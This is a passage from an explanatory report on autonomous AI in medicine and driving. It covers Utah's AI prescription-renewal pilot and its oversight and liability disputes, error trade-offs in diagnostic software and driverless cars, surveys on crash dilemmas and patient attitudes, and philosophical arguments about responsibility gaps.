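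The state has since changed the first threshold. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 renewals before it can move to the next stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the old rule, the software could have started renewing blood thinners by itself after doctors had checked mostly blood pressure pills. Even 250 checks per group can miss rare errors, because if doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

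### The licensing board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for its immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave blood thinners as an example, because they become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he said in an interview with Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

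The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It adds that the board's role is advisory. The doctor's approval addresses the demand for an immediate halt, but the board was mainly worried about the later phases, which would allow renewals that no doctor had assessed.

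Critics also objected that the software could work without the patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied on 6 May in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It conceded that a pharmacy network shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not blood tests, blood pressure readings or hospital notes, and that the missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

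The office answered that ordinary renewals often involve no more information. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of refill requests with little individual review, telehealth doctors often lack earlier records, and Utah pharmacists may give one emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The office considered requiring patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, but instead required Doctronic to recommend these steps and record why patients decline.

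The board thinks a renewal without a proper assessment is unsafe whoever approves it, so pointing out that some doctors rush renewals does not answer its objection. The comparison with ordinary practice is still partly fair, because a chatbot that asks eight sets of questions may well be more thorough than a doctor clearing a queue.

The office also argued that a strict requirement would add little safety, because the list already left out the drugs for which records matter most. The memo's own examples suggest otherwise. They include kidney tests for people taking metformin, liver tests for people taking statins, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking a common type of antidepressant. Metformin, several statins and several of those antidepressants are on the list. Later in the memo, the office proposed that Doctronic hold current laboratory results before renewing three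 drugs that prevent clots, and that patients taking them see a doctor after about 90 days. These safeguards are sensible, but by proposing them the office conceded that records matter for some drugs still on the list.

The office also worried about excluding people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah's adults. The strict option would have been less convenient for them, but it would not necessarily have excluded them, because they could have used a free telehealth appointment instead.

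### Access and cost

The case for the pilot is that going without a renewal can harm patients. Someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment may skip doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. Doctronic's proposal states that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the charge for a renewal at $4, while a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors costs $39.

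Doctronic and the state of Utah both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. This figure overstates what the chatbot could achieve. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributed only about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, and that share includes people who can't afford the drug.

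Easier renewals can also let health problems go unnoticed. Doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in and check for other problems, as Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A patient who has a doctor might go a year longer without a blood test, though a patient without one has no such visit to lose. About three months after launch, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

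### Results and expansion

In the first five months, according to results published by the state, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the others too cautious. Out of 100 requests, doctors would have held back six or seven renewals the software recommended and found about nine escalations unnecessary.

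A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had held back, and usually agreed with the software. Fierce Healthcare reported that counting approval by either doctor raises the agreement rate to 97%. But because the second review covered only disagreements, it could not have lowered the rate. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on information the software had gathered, so they could not easily notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. The state has started an independent review.

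The American College of Physicians argued in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the software is safe to use independently. Two doctors can agree on a renewal that later harms the patient, and the published results cover too short a period to show whether this happened. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after three months. That is reassuring about the service while doctors were checking it, but it is little evidence that the service would be safe without those checks.

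Doctronic also began with less evidence than the eye-screening system. In its main study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, Doctronic's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81%. The study did not test prescription renewals. The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the agency's permission.

In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, so autonomous renewals had not yet begun. The original agreement ran until October. On 27 October, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) still described Doctronic as testing renewals in Utah.

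Utah has also approved Legion Health to renew psychiatric medicines and August AI to handle other refills. Legion has to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's agreement lists the rate of agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no figure, and its 91% rate would fall below both of Legion's thresholds.

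Two newer pilots go beyond renewals. Expect Fitness assesses patients and sets physical therapy exercises. Nolla Health's software makes the initial diagnosis of mild acne and prescribes creams for it. At first, two doctors must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions. The company can apply to move to weekly checks only if doctors agree with the software at least 95% of the time and the software has missed no case that its safety rules should have stopped. Acne is a cautious place to start because mistakes are usually visible and seldom dangerous.

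Utah's AI office has also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the state's experiment. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI.

The Utah Medical Board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office. The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that when members discussed forming a working group in June, one member complained that the discussion had started with how to do this rather than whether to do it.

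### Who would answer for a bad renewal

Utah's AI office says that a doctor stands behind every prescription, which is issued under that doctor's licence, and that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the prescriber of record.

In the later phases, that doctor may never have seen the patient or the request. The protection is reasonable, because it would be harsh to take away the doctor's licence for a decision that software made. But it means the name on the bottle does not identify the person who judged the drug safe. The patient could still sue the doctor, who would then be close to a moral crumple zone, because the renewal carries the doctor's signature even though the doctor had little control over it.

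Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. The AI office now requires companies in the programme either to carry such insurance or to self-insure, which means paying claims from their own funds. Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be paid once a court finds someone liable or the insurer settles. It leaves open who is liable, and whether a court should judge the software by the standard of a careful doctor or as a product.

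However, when the AI office reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the limit above $200. The office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the limit for renewals. It now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Without that intervention, an injured patient might have had to challenge the terms successfully in court before arguing about the renewal itself.

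Doctronic also agreed to cover any claims arising from the pilot against the state's AI office and licensing division, although those two bodies allowed the software to be used on patients.

### Malpractice claims involving software

Mello and Guha reviewed American court decisions about injuries involving software in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024). Most of the decisions concerned older, conventional programs, so they mainly show how courts treated software before autonomous diagnosis became common. Some patients blamed defects in programs that hospitals used to manage care. Others sued doctors who had followed a program's wrong recommendation. Still others claimed that the software inside a device, such as a surgical robot, had malfunctioned.

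A doctor who follows an AI program's recommendation is negligent if a reasonably competent doctor would not have relied on it. The program's maker is usually liable only for a defect, as in the Tesla case. Proving a defect may require proposing a safer design, which is hard when nobody can fully trace the program's reasoning.

Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have yet to decide whether an AI system's maker is responsible for its mistakes, mainly because hardly anyone has asked them to. According to Tanner, Brian Anderson, head of the industry body Coalition for Health AI, said in October 2026 that in most states the health provider is still liable when an AI tool contributes to an injury. He described a standoff between hospitals and AI companies over who will be responsible for systems that act more independently. The American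 Medical Association wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to understand and reduce a tool's risks.

The closest recent ruling concerns a chatbot rather than a diagnostic system. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims over a chatbot that her son had used before his suicide. Companies have often argued that product-liability rules do not cover software because it is a service. The decision weakens that argument, but it came early in the case and does not bind other courts.

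Several obstacles keep claims over wrong machine diagnoses from reaching a judgment. The patient has to find out that software was involved. Utah makes Doctronic tell its users, but the woman in the hypothetical mammogram case might have known only that her letter reported a normal scan. She would then have to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome, which is difficult if the tumour was already advanced or treatment would have been the same. Expert witnesses are expensive, and a lawyer paid from the damages may turn down a case with modest harm.

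Federal law can also block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's most demanding review. IDx-DR went through a different process for new kinds of lower-risk devices, so this rule may not protect its maker. A patient's lawyer would still have to prepare for a dispute over whether the rule applies.

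If a claim survives all this, the insurer has good reason to settle before a judge writes an opinion, and a settlement sets no precedent. Mock-jury experiments can suggest how jurors might divide the blame, but they don't set precedent either.

Assistive systems add to the shortage of test cases. As long as a doctor approves each result, a patient can bring an ordinary malpractice claim against the doctor, and the court need not decide whether the software's maker was also at fault. Doctors approve each renewal in the first phase of Utah's program, so a bad renewal from those months would be a poor test of who is responsible for an autonomous one.

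### Comparing the three

| | Who volunteered | Who was assigned | Who is left to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | The maker, for wrong results in proper use | Clinic staff, to select patients, take photographs and arrange referrals | The maker for the result, the clinic for the rest |
| Utah renewals | Doctronic, through insurance, though its terms at first disclaimed liability | A doctor, as named prescriber | Doctronic and possibly that doctor |
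| Court claims | Usually nobody | The doctor or hospital that used the software | Usually the same doctor or hospital |

The maker of the eye-screening system offered to take responsibility for the part of the process it controls. In Utah, the state assigned a doctor to a decision the doctor might not control, and had to press the company to drop its disclaimers. If nobody has settled who is responsible beforehand, an injured patient has to choose whom to sue, and the doctor is usually the easiest defendant to identify.

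The party that compensates a patient for an error may also be different from the one that can explain it. A family doctor can tell a patient that the eye screening was wrong but probably not why. Doctronic has agreed to log every decision its software makes, so it should be able to reconstruct how a prescription was wrongly renewed. The doctor named on the prescription might not learn of the error until the patient makes a claim.

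## Which errors to prefer: the value choices in diagnosis and driving, and what surveys say about them

In its trial, the eye-screening system missed some people with disease and flagged some who were healthy. Developers of such software can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A doctor reading a scan faces the same choice but can make it separately for each patient. With a machine, someone sets the balance in advance for everyone it assesses.

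### Missed illness and false alarms

Diagnostic software typically gives each scan a score, and somebody picks the cut-off above which the clinic calls the patient back. A lower cut-off catches more ill people but also flags more healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, and can run its software at either of two settings.

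| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity | 85% | 95% |
| Illnesses found | 95 | 85 |
| Illnesses missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 1,485 | 495 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 6% | 15% |

The false alarms all come from the 9,900 healthy people, so even a low false alarm rate produces many of them. Moving from B to A finds 10 more illnesses and produces 990 more false alarms. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether finding one more illness justifies 99 more false alarms.

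Overall accuracy isn't enough to choose between the settings. Setting B gives the right answer for 9,490 people and setting A for 8,510, yet B misses three times as many illnesses. Software that declared all 10,000 people healthy would be right 99% of the time but would miss every illness.

Whether finding one more patient justifies 99 false alarms depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed cases. If a false alarm means a second photograph and a week of worry, while a missed case can end in blindness, A looks better. If a false alarm leads to a biopsy, and most of the missed illnesses grow slowly enough for the next screening to catch them, B may do less harm. Some of the ten extra patients may also gain nothing from an early diagnosis, because later treatment would have worked as well or the disease would never have troubled them. If early detection helps only two of the ten,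 there are 495 false alarms for each person helped.

The number of extra false alarms for each additional illness found also depends on the population. It equals the ratio of healthy to ill people, multiplied by the loss in specificity and divided by the gain in sensitivity. In the example, both changes are ten percentage points, so the number is 9,900 divided by 100, or 99. In a clinic where 500 of 10,000 patients are ill, the same two settings would differ by 950 false alarms and 50 detected illnesses, or 19 false alarms for each additional illness found. A developer who ships one cut-off to both places has accepted a very different trade-off in each, perhaps without noticing.

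A radiologist can accept a higher risk of false alarms for some patients than for others. She might act on a faint sign in a woman whose mother and sister both had breast cancer, and leave the same sign alone in a frail man of 88 who could not tolerate treatment. Software can allow for age or family history only if its developers gave it that information, but it applies the same rule to everybody, and outsiders can inspect the rule. Radiologists differ in how readily they call patients back, and few could say how many false alarms they would accept to find one more cancer. They seldom have to give such a number, which is partly why the figure of 99 is uncomfortable.

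Human review can change the calculation, depending on which scans the reviewer sees. Suppose a radiologist spends two minutes on each flagged scan before anyone contacts the patient, and correctly dismisses every false alarm. The 99 extra false alarms would then add a little over three hours of reading and frighten nobody, which makes setting A much more attractive. But a radiologist who sees only the 1,580 flagged scans cannot find the five illnesses that setting A missed. Those are among the other 8,420 scans, which the programme was meant to save radiologists from reading. Vara's software for clearing normal mammograms has the same limit.

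### Speed at a blind crossing

Driving decisions often trade safety against travel time. Suppose a driverless car can pass a crossing at 50 km/h or 30 km/h, and a parked van hides the pavement. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs about 14 m to stop from 50 km/h and about 5 m from 30 km/h. Driving at the slower speed adds 4.8 seconds to the journey for every 100 m.

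If a woman steps out 10 m ahead and each car starts to brake half a second later, the slower car stops about a metre short of her. The faster car covers 7 m before it begins to brake and hits her at about 44 km/h.

On nearly every trip, though, nobody steps out. If a fleet passes such crossings a million times and slows for 100 m each time, its passengers lose about 1,330 hours in total. If somebody steps out like this once in a million passes, that lost time prevents one serious collision, and most people would probably accept the delay. If it happens once in a hundred million passes, preventing one collision takes about 15 years of passengers' time, and it is less obvious that the fleet should slow. The true rate would differ from street to street, and slowing has risks of its own, such as an impatient driver behind who overtakes.

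A human driver judges by feel how fast to pass a pavement that is hidden from view, and may slow down near a school or speed up when late for work. A robotaxi company has to build an approach into its software, and every car in the fleet then follows it. Uber's one-second braking pause in Tempe was also a choice between errors, accepting later braking to reduce false alarms.

### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

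A woman who goes for screening does not know whether she is ill, so either kind of error could happen to her. Compared with setting B, setting A gives her a 1 in 1,000 chance that the software will find an illness it would otherwise miss, and roughly a 1 in 10 chance of a false alarm she would otherwise avoid. A screening programme could print both figures in its invitation letter and let her decide whether to take part.

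At the crossing, the passenger gains 4.8 seconds while the pedestrian bears most of the danger. The passenger chose the ride and accepted the company's terms, but the pedestrian never agreed to the risk and can avoid it only by staying off the street. Elected officials can accept the risk on the public's behalf, as they do when they set speed limits, but this is a weaker kind of consent because a pedestrian who voted against them faces the same cars.

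The people who choose the settings usually face neither risk themselves, and they have other reasons to favour one error. A hospital that pays for follow-up tests saves money with setting B. A developer that fears lawsuits over missed tumours may prefer setting A, since patients have little reason to sue over a false alarm that a second test quickly corrects. A robotaxi company wants short journeys but could lose its permits if one of its cars kills someone. These incentives may or may not favour the setting that patients or pedestrians would choose.

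In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 53% of American adults said they had little or no say in whether their doctors use AI, while 17% said they had a great deal or quite a bit. Some 63% wanted more say, and 72% thought it highly important to be told when their care involves AI. In Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare*, a November 2025 poll of 1,000 adults, many respondents wanted health systems to get their permission before using AI to diagnose patients or choose treatments.

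A notice that the clinic uses AI would partly meet these wishes. But it would be the same whether the software missed 5 illnesses or 15, so a patient who consented based on it would not know which errors the software's settings favour.

### The dispute over crash dilemmas

Public debate about driverless cars has paid more attention to a stranger choice, adapted from the trolley problem. In the original, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, the driver of a runaway tram can let it kill five people or steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the version for cars, the brakes fail, and the car can either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger.

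Many engineers and philosophers think these dilemmas are of little use to car makers. Few crashes offer exactly two options with certain results, and a car that detects people early enough to count them can usually brake. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids add that the trolley problem leaves out probabilities and responsibility for the danger, both of which designers have to consider in real crashes. Designers also have months to consult other people, whereas the tram driver has seconds. Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that ordinary situations, such as a crosswalk with poor visibility, deserve the attention instead.

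Defenders of the dilemmas reply that ordinary driving contains the same conflict in a less dramatic form. When a car passes a cyclist while a lorry approaches, moving away from the cyclist makes her safer but brings the passenger closer to the lorry. Over millions of such passes, a shift of 20 cm could change how many cyclists and how many passengers die, even though nobody picked a victim. The invented crash is useful, even if no car ever faces it, because it makes this conflict hard to overlook.

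Both sides therefore agree that designers distribute risk between people. They disagree about whether the dilemmas help anyone do it well, and the critics have the better case. Deciding that one passenger should die to save ten pedestrians does not settle how much extra risk a passenger should accept to make a cyclist slightly safer. It also does not help with the blind crossing, where slowing down harms nobody and designers must decide how much delay a small risk justifies.

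### Cars people approve of but would not buy

The best-known survey on these dilemmas found a conflict between what people approve of and what they want for themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) put crash scenarios to nearly 2,000 people in six online surveys for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Science* in 2016. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

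Participants were much less keen to own such a car, especially when they imagined a family member riding in it. They also disapproved of regulations requiring cars to minimise deaths, and said they would be less likely to buy a car regulated this way. The median likelihood of buying, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because each person would like others to ride in cars that minimise deaths but would prefer to ride in one that protects its own passengers. A government could normally solve such a problem by applying one rule to everyone, but here that could lead to more deaths overall if driverless cars prevent many ordinary crashes and a rule about very rare ones puts buyers off.

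The conflict may be narrower than it appears. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) argues that the same results show a slight preference for the car that minimises deaths among participants who imagined riding alone, and notes that most car journeys carry only one person. The participants were also rating hypothetical cars. Someone choosing a real car would consider price, comfort and general safety too, and might never ask how it would behave if its brakes failed.

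Driving dilemmas remain artificial even when people face them in a simulator. In the virtual-reality experiments in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), participants had to choose which of two lanes to drive down, knowing that they would hit whatever stood in it. They generally spared the larger number of figures. The choice felt more immediate than one on a questionnaire, but participants still could not stop.

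### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website, extended this research worldwide. In each scenario, a driverless car's brakes had failed, and visitors chose between two outcomes of the crash. The scenarios varied the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status. They also varied whether the victims were people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Visitors could compare their answers with other people's.

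*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, drew on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants also tended to spare people of higher status, such as an executive over a homeless person. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia, so a company that wanted its cars to follow local opinion would have to program them differently across countries.

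The huge number of answers makes chance error small but does not make the sample representative. Visitors found the site for themselves, and many were university-educated men in their twenties and thirties. An older population might feel differently about sparing the young.

A more basic objection is that the Moral Machine forced visitors to choose between, say, killing an old man and killing a young one, even if they thought age should not matter. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat both equally in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), and most participants chose it over favouring people by characteristics such as age, sex or status. The Moral Machine may therefore have recorded whom people favour when forced to discriminate, though many of them would rather the car did not discriminate.

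Designers could treat people equally in several ways when a car's brakes fail. The car could take into account only the number of people at risk, stay in its lane, or choose at random. These rules would kill different people, so designers still have to choose among them. But equal treatment does require them to leave age, sex and status out of the software's calculations. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had reached much the same conclusion in 2017. Engineers can meet this requirement without first solving the trolley problem or building software to guess a pedestrian's age or income.

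### What patients say about unsupervised diagnosis

Surveys about medicine cover situations closer to people's experience. In recent American surveys, patients consistently say they want a professional involved. The share who are comfortable with AI varies from survey to survey, apparently largely because the questions differ.

In June 2026, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults for Pasquini's *Americans Open to AI in Healthcare but Want Human Oversight* (2026). According to FingerLakes1.com's *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), 60% would feel uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, and 30% would be comfortable. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026), by a research group that studies medical AI, reports that a smaller share of Americans, one in four, are comfortable with their doctor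 using it.

Gallup's survey, published in November, looks much more favourable. Over half of adults said they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if a clinician could review and override them, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*. Pew's question about relying on AI did not include this condition. The polls also differed in other ways, so the gap between their results is not a precise measure of the effect of an override, but it suggests that promising one makes a large difference.

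Pew's respondents also accepted AI more readily for some tasks than for others. More than half were open to AI analysing scans and laboratory results under professional supervision, according to CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* (2026). For translating health information, 52% accepted AI with human review and another 26% accepted it without. Only 5% would let AI make insurance decisions alone, and 46% wanted it kept out of them. A mistranslation can do serious harm, so the danger of an error does not fully explain the difference. People may also care whether the party using the software gains from a wrong answer, as an insurer can when it refuses a claim.

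A University of Michigan study came closer to the actual trade-off by having people choose between medical visits with different features. Accuracy mattered most to respondents, who favoured software that performed at least as well as specialists. They were 18.4% more likely to choose a visit with AI when a clinician was present, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026). In Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now*, the researchers conclude that patients are far more comfortable with AI in a system that includes oversight and human judgment.

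These results leave open whether people would choose the most accurate reading or a doctor's approval if they couldn't have both. A patient might want both, and normally assumes that needing a doctor's approval makes the reading more accurate. If doctors sometimes overruled correct readings, she would have to decide which she wanted more.

Comfort also varies with income. In the Pew survey, 43% of higher-income adults were comfortable with AI in their diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. This complicates the argument that autonomous software will help people who struggle to see a doctor, because poorer people are more likely to have that difficulty. They may suspect that they will get the software while richer patients keep the doctor. They might still prefer software to no care at all, but a question about comfort doesn't measure that preference.

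### What doctors say

Doctors are enthusiastic about AI mainly where it helps with their own work. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 American doctors in January and February. More than three-quarters thought AI improved their ability to care for patients. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to help with diagnosis.

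Nearly half of the doctors surveyed said they would never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. The question was about patients acting on their own, so a doctor who answered "never" could still welcome certified software that clears normal scans in a hospital. In the same survey, 85% wanted to be consulted about, or responsible for, adopting AI in their practice, and the doctors' top regulatory priorities included clear rules on liability for errors.

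Sermo, a company that runs an online network for doctors, polled them on the most important safeguard before AI recommendations affect patient care. Mandatory review by a doctor came first with 53%, followed by regulatory oversight with 20% and telling patients about the AI with 18%. Doctors know better than most people how a diagnosis can go wrong, but they also have an interest in remaining necessary. Their knowledge and their interest are both reasons to consider their preference, and somebody still has to test whether review by doctors works.

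Clinicians seem to underestimate how open patients are to AI. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 36% of primary care clinicians think their patients are comfortable with decisions made by AI, about 20 percentage points below the share of patients who say they are. Part of the gap may arise because clinicians picture software that no one can overrule. The paper also reports that 89% of providers had used AI in the past year, but only 20% had received formal training in it. Patients who say they are comfortable because a clinician can overrule the software may be assuming that clinicians have had more training than most have.

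### What stated preferences can justify

Surveys give good support to rules requiring disclosure. If 72% of people think it highly important to know when AI is involved in their care, a hospital that does not tell them is withholding information its patients want, whether or not they are right to worry. Similarly, if a car maker learns that buyers expect a car to protect its passengers first, it should tell them if theirs will not.

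Surveys are a much weaker guide to which error is better. Even if most Moral Machine visitors preferred to save the executive over the homeless person, it would be unfair to build that preference into a car. If most passengers voted for higher speeds past hidden pavements, following that vote would be unfair too, because the people put at risk are not the ones answering. A survey on that question should at least count pedestrians' answers separately.

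The demand for human review also doesn't show that reviewers catch errors. People may want it for other reasons, such as having somebody who can explain the result, or somebody to blame if it is wrong. A hospital could satisfy some of these wishes without having a doctor read every scan, for instance by guaranteeing each patient a conversation with a radiologist on request. Pollsters would have to ask people why they want a human involved to find out whether that would be enough.

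Survey answers also change, and people do not always act on them. The share of Americans open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026, according to *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* (Becker's Physician Leadership, 2026). Yet Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), which commissioned that survey, reports that 62% use AI to help understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care. In a survey by West Health and Gallup, only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, and 11% said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe.

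This heavy use does not prove that people accept AI despite what they tell pollsters, though a company might take it that way. Someone who consults a chatbot because her next appointment is three weeks away shows only that she prefers it to waiting. She may also intend to check its answer with a doctor, which she could not do if the software had already judged her scan normal and nobody planned to look at it again.

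Caution about early conclusions is therefore sensible, as *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) urged after the first results on crash dilemmas. Better survey questions would help. For example, a screening programme could show people how many misses and false alarms each of the two settings produces, explain what each error leads to, and ask which setting they would choose for themselves. If most people chose setting A after learning that it meant 99 extra false alarms for each illness found, that would be a much better reason to use it than a poll showing that 30% or 50% of people are comfortable with AI. The programme would still owe an explanation to anyone who preferred B and had an unnecessary biopsy.

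## Philosophical arguments about responsibility and moral burden

Surveys show that many people want a human to take responsibility for a machine's decision, but they can't show whether anyone deserves blame when the decision goes wrong. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that sometimes nobody deserves blame, and *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Much of the later writing on medical software and driverless cars responds to one or both papers.

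### The argument for a responsibility gap

People ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine's behaviour between its maker and its user. The maker explains in the instructions what the machine will do, and a user who follows them takes over control of the machine and responsibility for it. For example, the person who lit a candle is responsible if it sets fire to a house in normal use, but the maker is responsible if it explodes. Matthias thinks learning software disrupts this division because it derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Some systems also keep changing while in use, so the maker cannot tell the user exactly what to expect.

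Combined, the two arguments run as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning system decides by itself, the people who built it, chose it or switched it on may lack that control and foresight.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
4. Some harms therefore leave nobody who deserves blame, although a person who had made the same decision might have deserved it.

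The comparison with a person is needed because nobody deserves blame for a lightning strike either, and nobody calls that a responsibility gap.

Matthias gives the example of software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy samples in places with no experienced pathologist. Its programmers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it tells some healthy people that they are ill. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmers, who did the best they could. An expert cannot check each result, because the software is meant for places without experts. But the programmers chose to accept more false alarms, and a healthy patient who underwent treatment could fairly ask them to defend that choice.

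### The premises in a clinic and on a street

In one version of the invented mammogram case, the developer tested the software properly, the clinic used it as intended, its results stayed within the agreed limits, and nobody delayed anything.

The developer and the clinic knew from tests roughly how many tumours the software would miss, but nobody could have foreseen that it would miss this woman's. Matthias considers the developer's and clinic's knowledge irrelevant, because a statistic about a system does not settle who is responsible for a particular error. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) takes the opposite view, using the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure and could not have known when it would come, but he is still responsible because he knew the risk and chose to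 drive.

This example shows that a person can deserve blame without controlling the event, as long as they controlled whether to take the risk. The chapter then treats the occupant of a self-driving car the same way, which is less convincing. The driver with epilepsy exposed cyclists to much more danger than other drivers do, and he could have taken a bus. Someone who takes a driverless taxi that drives more safely than she does reduces the danger to cyclists. She knew that the taxi might hit somebody, but bus passengers accept the same kind of risk. People deserve blame for taking unreasonable risks, so a responsibility gap remains possible when everyone involved took a reasonable one.

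The premise about lost control and foresight fits some errors better than others. In the other invented case, the driverless car hit a man who stepped out from behind a van at dusk. If the car was going too fast past a hidden pavement, the engineers who set its speed had both control and foresight. If its speed was sensible but the software briefly mistook the man for a road sign, nobody chose that error or could have predicted it. Matthias expects useful systems to learn while they operate, which would make such errors harder to predict. A company can avoid part of this problem by releasing only tested versions that don't change in use, so somebody can deserve blame for deciding to let the software change unsupervised.

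Few writers dispute that today's machines cannot deserve blame. Sparrow imagines docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it. These measures might satisfy a wish for revenge, but he argues that they would be punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, adds that blame is meant to make wrongdoers recognise the moral reasons they ignored and behave better in future. Engineers can repair the mammogram software by retraining it to miss fewer tumours, but this does not make it recognise moral reasons. Christian List has compared some AI systems to organisations, which people hold responsible. But an organisation can apologise and pay because people act for it. If the company's staff have to do this for the software too, blaming the software amounts to blaming the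 company.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that the commander does not control, yet is too young to be fully responsible for them. Sparrow concludes that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for the deaths that follow. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same example to show that the commander is responsible. The commander is clearly to blame, but largely because arming a child is wrong whatever the child then does. A clinic that uses well-tested screening software has done nothing comparable, so the example doesn't show that the clinic is to blame for a missed tumour.

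### Doubts about the gap and its importance

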